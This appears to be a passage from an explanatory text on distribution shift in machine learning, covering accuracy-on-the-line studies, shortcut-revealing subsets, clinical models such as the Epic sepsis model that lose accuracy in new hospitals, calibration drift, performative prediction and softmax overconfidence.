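Accuracy can fall on changed data even when a model doesn't rely on a shortcut, for example because photographs from a new camera are darker or blurrier. Comparing many models is a better test, because if shortcuts were the main problem, the models that exploit them most should do best on ordinary test data and worst after the shift. Miller and colleagues compared more than 3,000 models and found that those that did better on ordinary test data usually also did better after the shift.

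Researchers took pairs of datasets and trained a range of models on the first dataset in each pair, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the first dataset on the horizontal axis of a graph, and its accuracy on data from the second (its out-of-distribution accuracy) on the vertical axis. For most pairs, the points lay close to a rising straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line.

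The axes do not show plain percentages. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which would bend the line near the top, so the researchers applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹. It converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the line for some shift is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − 0.5

A model with 84.1% accuracy before the shift scores 69.1% after it, a loss of 15 points. A model that starts at 97.7% scores 93.3%, a loss of only about 4 points.

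The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of variation in the transformed out-of-distribution accuracies that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Training data | Out-of-distribution test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | New photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
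| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

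The fits are close in every row but the last. In the experiments on small photographs, changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Existing theory gave no reason to expect this, because the points could have fallen anywhere within its bounds.

Miller and colleagues inferred that, for shifts like these, better ordinary accuracy reliably brings better out-of-distribution accuracy. This implies that a developer who wants a robust model should build a more accurate one. Consistent with this, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented standard training did as well as methods designed for changed data. Miller and colleagues were more cautious than some later readers and left open whether raising ordinary accuracy was the only or best way to gain robustness.

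A model's accuracy on changed data can also be predictable from its accuracy on the original data and still be much lower. The satellite models lie almost exactly on a line, but the model in Koh and colleagues' example was right on only a third of the African images.

Camelyon17 was the clearest exception to the correlation. Accuracy on the new hospital's images still varied widely between models when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which trains models on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. The correlation also did not hold for photographs with some kinds of artificial damage, such as random noise, much as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with 50 copies of one network.

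### Which models and which shifts

The line may partly reflect which models the researchers chose to compare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Teney and colleagues compared a more diverse selection of models and found that the correlation is sometimes inverse on real-world datasets. Teney and colleagues suspected that the design of earlier studies had hidden such cases.

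The example of cows and camels suggests how this could happen. Suppose standard training always produces classifiers that use the ground when fog hides the animal. Every classifier on the graph then shares this weakness, and they differ mainly in how well they recognise a clearly visible animal. Better recognition raises accuracy on both test sets, so the points slope upwards.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks are misspecified because they contain no shift that makes shortcuts harmful, and so can't measure whether a model resists them.

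A shift can weaken a shortcut without making it harmful. Take the foggy tenth of the photographs again, but suppose that the animal is still partly visible, so that its shape gives the right answer 80% of the time. A classifier that uses only shape gets all the clear photographs right and scores 98% everywhere. A second classifier uses the ground whenever there is fog, and its accuracy depends on how often the ground agrees with the label in those photographs:

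| How often the ground agrees | Shape only | Ground in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 98% | 99% |
| 85% | 98% | 98.5% |
| 70% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 98% | 91% |

When the ground agrees 85% of the time, the second classifier has lost accuracy because of its shortcut but is still more accurate than the first, so a graph of the two would slope upwards. The first classifier becomes more accurate only when the ground agrees less than 80% of the time, because the ground is then a worse guide than the half-hidden animal.

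An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states the general condition that the shortcut's correlation with the answer must reverse in the test data, as in the last row, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The 70% row is a simple case of a weaker signal, since the ground still indicates the right answer more often than not.

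Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts. They showed that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line (a strong correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data) disappears. A benchmark with a strong line therefore does not meet the conditions. The absence of a line does not prove that a benchmark meets them, because a line can also disappear for other reasons, such as large random differences between training runs.

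The shift in ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, does reverse the shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which colour is linked to the label in the same way in two groups of images and in the opposite way in a third. The baseline methods were accurate on the first two groups and did badly on the third. Adding another group with the usual link left a wide gap between typical and worst-case accuracy, but adding one with the opposite link made the gap much smaller.

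Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original data also tended to have higher accuracy on the changed data. They recommend finding better test data by looking for events that naturally break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). In a set of chest X-rays, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looked for the tube could miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient. Testing the model on X-rays from another hospital might not expose this fault, because doctors there also insert tubes after diagnosis. A benchmark built from the two hospitals' archives might therefore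 show "accuracy on the line", even though the model would be useless for the patients who most need a diagnosis.

The audit does not settle how much damage shortcuts do in practice. If researchers have collected many natural shifts and seldom found one where relying on a shortcut makes the model less accurate, perhaps such shifts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related view, that a correlation is not spurious if it holds across the new data as a whole. They reply that a correlation may hold on average and still fail in many cases.

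### Subsets hidden by the average

The evidence comes from OODSelect, a procedure that searches the out-of-distribution test data for examples on which better models do worse. In photographs from one wildlife camera, for instance, the examples it selected included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those it left out included bobcats in daylight at the centre of the picture.

The researchers first trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. Let zᵢⱼ be 1 if model i is right on example j and 0 if it is wrong, and let sⱼ be 1 if example j is in the subset and 0 if it is not. For a subset of S examples, model i's accuracy is

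accuracyᵢ(s) = (1/S) Σⱼ sⱼ zᵢⱼ

OODSelect searches for a subset of S examples that makes the correlation between accuracy on the subset and ordinary accuracy as low as possible, with both on the probit scale. Trying every subset is impossible, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty if their sum differs from S.

The researchers ran the search for many values of S and treated correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. The table shows the largest subsets they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

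| Test data | Size of subset | Correlation, all test data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour patches, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects, another photo collection | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
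| Tumour patches, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife, new camera location | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects, sketches | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, the rising line over the full test set depends on the 16,433 images outside the subset. For the online comments, the correlation is back at 0.98 at a size of 50,000, but they report no sizes between 25,000 and 50,000, so a subset somewhat larger than 25,000 might also qualify.

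The share of X-rays on which better models fail more often could be considerably smaller than the 77% in the subset. Images that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, do not change how the models compare, so the search can add them without weakening the correlation much. It can even add some images on which better models do better. A strong negative correlation also does not show how much accuracy is lost. It would be −1 whether accuracy on the subset fell in a straight line by one point or by thirty from the worst model to the best.

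### Whether chance could produce these subsets

Anyone who searches 70,000 images for those on which better models do worse will find some, even if all the failures are random. The number found depends on how many models are used. Suppose the models have an average accuracy of 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and every image is equally hard. A right-or-wrong score with an average of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the true correlation between a model's accuracy and its success on any one image is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. With n models, the measured correlation differs from this by roughly 1/√n. With 20 models, the error is about 0.22, and worse models would appear to do better on more than a quarter of the images by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used about 1,080 models to select the chest X-rays, which reduces the error to 0.03, so this would happen on only about one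 image in the whole set.

This calculation is too generous because it treats the models as independent, when similar models make similar mistakes. A better safeguard is to test the selected images on models that weren't used to select them. If the failures were random, these new models would do about as well on those images as on any others, and the correlation would become positive again. The researchers set aside a fifth of their models for this test and took their final results from those models. They also selected images with some families of network and tested them on others, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The strength of the correlation changed, but it stayed negative on the chest X-rays.

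Random subsets gave positive correlations, mostly close to those for the full data. Selecting the images that looked least like the training data also often gave positive correlations, and never produced the inverse patterns that OODSelect found, so unfamiliar appearance alone does not explain those patterns.

The researchers say that comparing ranks leaves their conclusions unchanged. This is true for the chest X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and the sketches, so those two inversions may depend on a few models with extreme scores.

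Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger subsets, but the cause need not be a shortcut. Wrong labels could have the same effect. A model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, so better models would score worse on a collection of such images, and new models would repeat the pattern. To guard against this, the researchers selected the images that the most models got wrong, and they report correlations near zero. On the smallest of these sets the correlation is exactly zero, probably because every model failed on every image, so accuracy did not vary. But the correlation is −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, so difficult or mislabelled images may explain part of the effect. The X-ray collections also followed different annotation guidelines. Where the guidelines differ, a model that learned the old ones better would score worse on the new images. This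 would be concept shift, which can occur without a shortcut.

The subsets selected for different values of S overlapped more than arbitrary selections would, which suggests that the search kept returning to the same images. The researchers report that among the chest X-rays, pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full data. The subset also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. The researchers conclude from such comparisons that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, but a difference of seven percentage points is modest evidence for that. For the ordinary photographs, they asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The answers included frost, motion blur and extreme weather, but the researchers call the results inconsistent.

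Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, did not show the inverse pattern. The researchers tested them without training them on these tasks, and the lowest correlation between their accuracy on the usual test data and on the selected images was 0.62. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness. If the models had never seen these datasets, both sets of images were out-of-distribution for them. But the datasets are public, so the models may instead have seen all the test images during training.

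## Moving a model to a new place, time or purpose

Hospitals test prediction models more directly than benchmarks do, because they use the models on real patients instead of test sets chosen by researchers, and they usually find out later what was wrong with the patients. Researchers have measured how models perform when they are moved to another hospital and when the hospital using them changes. In one documented case, health systems used a model's output for a purpose it did not suit.

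Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that predicts double the true risk for every patient has the same AUROC as one that predicts the true risk.

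### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

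The first figure was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. When the researchers scored the same network on each hospital's X-rays separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained on one hospital alone. The rest of the network's apparent skill came from distinguishing the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so the hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia.

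In the X-rays Zech and colleagues studied, the hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. If we pick one of each at random, then in 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs the case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, and someone who knew only the hospitals would rank them correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from a single hospital and count as ties, each worth half a correct ranking. That gives an AUROC of about 0.86 without using the images, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

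A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. To test whether the pneumonia networks used such clues, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the correlation between hospital and disease caused the failure.

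Training within a single hospital would not have removed the problem. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards.

No doctor used these networks on patients, but the researchers simulated a screening test that caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At the two training hospitals, the pooled network would have wrongly flagged 29% of people without pneumonia. In Indiana it would have flagged 77% of them, and most of those people would then have had some kind of unnecessary follow-up. A network could also make the opposite error, giving a patient with pneumonia a low score because the X-ray came from a clinic where few people have it. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases, so the figures for that site are rough. The pooled network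 scored higher there than the networks trained on one hospital, so pooling may well have been worthwhile, but it made the score at the training hospitals a poor predictor of the score elsewhere.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by an extreme response to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts on 6,971 stays (18%), of which about 12% involved sepsis.

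Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.

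The question had changed along with the hospital, so the drop to 0.63 does not measure the effect of the new hospital alone. Location still seems to matter. Outside tests of the original model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

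A missed case can be fatal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But a missing alert causes a delay only if the staff also overlook the illness, and the Michigan study did not count how many patients were harmed that way. It found that the model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of the total and roughly the most it could have helped. False alarms can also take up nursing time, expose patients to antibiotics, and make staff tired of alerts, according to Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) in *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

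Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It outperformed the original everywhere, but the results varied a good deal:

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
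|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same score means different things in different places. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. Even at the best site, about three in four flagged visits were false alarms. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using the revised model and more than 100 still using the original.

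### Appendicitis models in a second hospital

A model can lose accuracy in a new hospital even when it relies on no obvious shortcut. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) took models trained on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg, Germany, and tested them on 301 children in Düsseldorf. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.85 for diagnosing appendicitis and from 0.90 to 0.75 for recognising complicated cases, such as a burst appendix. The measurements that mattered most for diagnosis, such as the diameter of the appendix, made medical sense and were the same in both cities.

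The two departments saw different patients. The one in Regensburg belonged to a specialised children's hospital that also admitted children with vague abdominal pain for observation. The one in Düsseldorf was in a general hospital, where family doctors tended to refer children once appendicitis was fairly clear. In the study, 76% of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis, compared with 57% in Regensburg. Staff also recorded ultrasound findings differently, and the Düsseldorf data lacked one measurement entirely. Adding most of the Düsseldorf records to the training data recovered only part of the lost performance.

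A third model predicted whether a child would have surgery. Surgeons operated on 38% of the children in Regensburg and 81% in Düsseldorf. Some of that difference reflects who was ill, but some probably reflects local habit. If so, the same child could have a different "correct" answer in each city, which would be concept shift, and a hospital that treated the prediction as advice would be following another hospital's customs.

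How the researchers established the diagnosis may also account for part of the drop. If a child had surgery, the diagnosis came from examining the removed appendix. Otherwise, the researchers inferred it from a symptom score and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound, both of which the model also received as inputs. The inferred diagnoses are easier to predict, and they covered about 62% of the children in Regensburg but only about 20% in Düsseldorf. The figure of 0.96 may therefore have been too high from the start.

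The study used old records, so the models did not affect any child's treatment. In clinical use, a missed case could delay surgery until the appendix burst, and a false alarm could lead to a needless operation. With the original cut-off, the severity model detected a smaller share of the complicated cases in Düsseldorf.

### Changes over time in one organisation

Even if a model stays in one place, its deployment distribution can come to differ from its training distribution, sometimes within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original Epic sepsis model before and after COVID-19 arrived. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining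 patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been right, but the study did not measure accuracy. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

Slower changes are harder to notice. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicted which patients would need intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D predicted bad outcomes from scans. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time. Kopanitsa compared their performance in pre-deployment tests, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

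As well as the AUROC, the study measured calibration, the agreement between stated risks and how often the predicted event happens. One fits a line of the form

log-odds of actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. When the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme.

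| System | AUROC before use | First 6 months | Later | Slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

System A's calibration intercept had fallen to −0.36 in the later period. If the reported slope and intercept belong to the same fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% then had an actual risk of about 65%, while a prediction of 20% was still roughly right. The first patient was still at higher risk than the second, so this error does not lower the AUROC. But a ward that calls a specialist whenever the predicted risk exceeds 70% would call one for some patients whose actual risk is below that limit. Calibration can therefore fail before ranking does, because anything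 that shifts or compresses everyone's risk makes calibration worse immediately but lowers the AUROC only if it changes the order of patients.

Kopanitsa's statement that calibration failed first across all the systems is a little too strong. Systems A and B fit it well, but System D's AUROC dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when the change in its calibration slope was still within the margin of error.

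The study also found that the loss of calibration had almost no association with shifts in patients' demographics in any system. It was much more clearly associated with changes in workflow, meaning how and when staff produced the data. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope, compared with 0.05 for demographics. The missing items were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results that had not yet arrived, and forms that nurses had not yet completed. The model then has less information about the patient than it had in training, so its predictions should be less certain, but it does not adjust for the missing information and continues to give extreme predictions. Missing inputs are useful as an early alarm because they are visible immediately, while confirmed diagnoses take days or weeks.

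These are associations, as Kopanitsa acknowledges, and each system contributed at most 24 monthly observations. Missing data increased over the period while calibration declined, and two series that both trend will correlate even when neither affects the other, although the pooled analysis did adjust for time. The finding about patients also has a narrow scope. If the organisation's patients hardly changed in two years, the study could not have detected the effect of a change in patients, which COVID-19 suggests can be large. The study covered only four anonymous systems in one organisation, so the sizes of the effects may differ at other hospitals.

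### A new purpose for the same output

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) described five mistakes that designers make when they ignore a system's social setting. One is the portability trap, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines, in their words, as failing to understand how a tool built for one social context may mislead or do harm when reused in another. Programmers are prone to it because they learn to write modular code that works anywhere. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) predicts that general-purpose models will increase the risk, because they make it tempting to work without specialists who know which data to use and when an output looks wrong. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) gives the example of fairness methods that treat lending and pretrial detention alike. Both involve scoring people by risk, but a mistake can deny someone a loan in one case and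 their freedom in the other.

Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to decide which patients should receive extra help managing their care. Its developers had trained it to predict future healthcare costs, and the health systems used its predictions as a measure of future need. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than other patients who were equally ill, largely because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores and identified too few of those with high needs.

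Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other will cost only $6,000 because they have trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts both costs exactly would work well for setting a budget. But if the same predictions are used to give help only to people above $8,000, the second person gets none. The mistake is treating cost as a measure of need, and checking how accurately the model predicts costs would not reveal it.

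Smaller changes of purpose also affect how good a model appears. Dutta and colleagues ran the revised Epic model in the background of 198,494 hospital visits and evaluated the same set of scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one researchers usually use, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

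### When predictions change the data

People act on predictions, and their actions can change the data later used to test or retrain the model. This happened to the lender whose applicants bought Oxford shoes, and it happens in hospitals too. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to treat a patient early, and the patient never needs intensive care. The alert will look like a false alarm in the records, even though it was correct and useful. Kopanitsa calls this label feedback but did not model it. Label feedback might explain some of the apparent loss of calibration in Systems A and B, whose outputs were meant to prompt action. But the share of System A's patients who went to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so the effect on System A was probably small.

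The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In their test of the revised Epic model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can lead staff to do both, so a false alarm may help to produce the label that makes it count as correct. The researchers accept that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. It is somewhat reassuring that they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, but the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old one.

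Perdomo and colleagues put the problem in general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once people use a model with those settings. The developer then wants a low value of

E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)

Here z is an input with its correct answer, and ℓ is the loss. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the data used to evaluate them. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use returns the same model. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model when the loss function is well behaved and the model's effect on the data is weak enough. When the effect is stronger, retraining may never converge.

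Predictive policing, in which police send patrols to places where software forecasts crime, shows that a stable model can still mislead. In a hypothetical district, the police would record 10 crimes a week with ordinary patrols, and each predicted crime attracts enough extra patrols to record another half a crime on average. If the model predicts θ crimes, the police record 10 + 0.5θ. A prediction of 10 leads to 15 recorded crimes. Retrained on that figure, the model predicts 15, and the police record 17.5. The numbers approach 20, where the forecast matches the number of recorded crimes every week. Half of those crimes are recorded only because of the forecast, and the amount of crime has not changed. If each predicted crime led to 1.2 extra records instead of 0.5, the numbers would grow until the police ran out of patrols.

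The feedback between patrols and crime records does harm when the police compare districts. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but heavier patrols in the past have left 60 records in one and 40 in the other. If the police divide their patrols 60 to 40, and record crimes in proportion to patrols, the new records will again be 60 to 40. People in the first district will keep facing more stops and arrests, and the data will seem to justify it. If the police send every patrol to the first district, the second will soon look free of crime. Dividing each district's records by its number of patrols would show that crime is equal, as long as both districts still get patrols. Using residents' reports would also weaken this feedback, since they depend less on where the police go.

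### Rules about intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess creditworthiness, the training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. Under these rules, a provider that meant to sell a pneumonia detector across Europe would find it hard to defend testing it only at the two hospitals that supplied its training data.

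Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found that "representative" can mean typical, proportionate to the population, or merely broad in coverage. They also argue that no sample can match a population in every respect, so a dataset that suits one purpose may not suit another. The Act's reference to the intended purpose is consistent with that conclusion, but the Act leaves providers to decide which respects matter.

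Under the Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions and, where they control the input data, make sure that it suits the intended purpose. Anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. A separate rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after release, so it would not cover Kopanitsa's four systems, which stayed fixed while the hospital changed.

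As adopted, the Act set most of its high-risk rules to start in August 2026, and those for systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

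## Why a failing model stays confident, and how failure is detected

Unlike hospitals, many organisations never learn which of a model's predictions were right. Often their only warning is the model's confidence score for each answer. Distribution shift tends to lower accuracy more than confidence, so the scores become less reliable as errors become more common. Other methods of detecting failure also miss some of the errors that shortcuts cause.

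### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence in its answer. If the scores for cow, camel and horse are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, even if the image shows something else, such as a tractor. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' scores. If the classes are cow and camel, scores of −50 and −55 give "cow" a probability of 99.3%, exactly as scores of 5 and 0 would. An input far from every class can therefore receive a high probability for one of them just because it lies on one side of a boundary between two classes, as Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious-Aware Prototype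 Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

In many networks, confidence even rises with distance from the training data. These networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a simple linear formula in each. If we multiply an input by a growing number t, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each score has the form

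zₖ = t vₖ + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The gap between the two highest scores then grows in proportion to t. With v equal to 2, 1 and 0 and a equal to zero, the top probability is 67% at t = 1 and 99.995% at t = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that these networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

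*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixels have a maximum brightness, so the values in a photograph can't be scaled up without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't explain every confident error on realistic images. Learned shortcuts can also cause such errors, for example when vivid sand in an image produces a high score for "camel".

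Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on images far from the training data, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability dominates as inputs move far from the training data. A picture of a cow on a beach may not be far enough from that data for either method to help.

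### Calibration before and after a shift

A classifier is well calibrated when, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The table shows an invented model that is perfectly calibrated before a shift and overconfident after it, with 1,000 predictions in each case.

| Stated confidence | Predictions before | Accuracy before | Predictions after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
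| 55% | 100 | 55% | 200 | 35% |
| 75% | 200 | 75% | 300 | 45% |
| 95% | 700 | 95% | 500 | 65% |

Average confidence falls from 87% to 81%, but accuracy falls from 87% to 53%. The usual summary of this gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by its number of predictions n_b:

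ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

In this example, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.28 after the shift. But a low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. If the model had assigned 87% confidence to every image before the shift, its ECE would also have been 0, but its confidence scores would not have helped distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

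Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as a shift grows. They trained models on images, text and records of advertising clicks, then altered the test data by increasing amounts. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used to estimate confidence.

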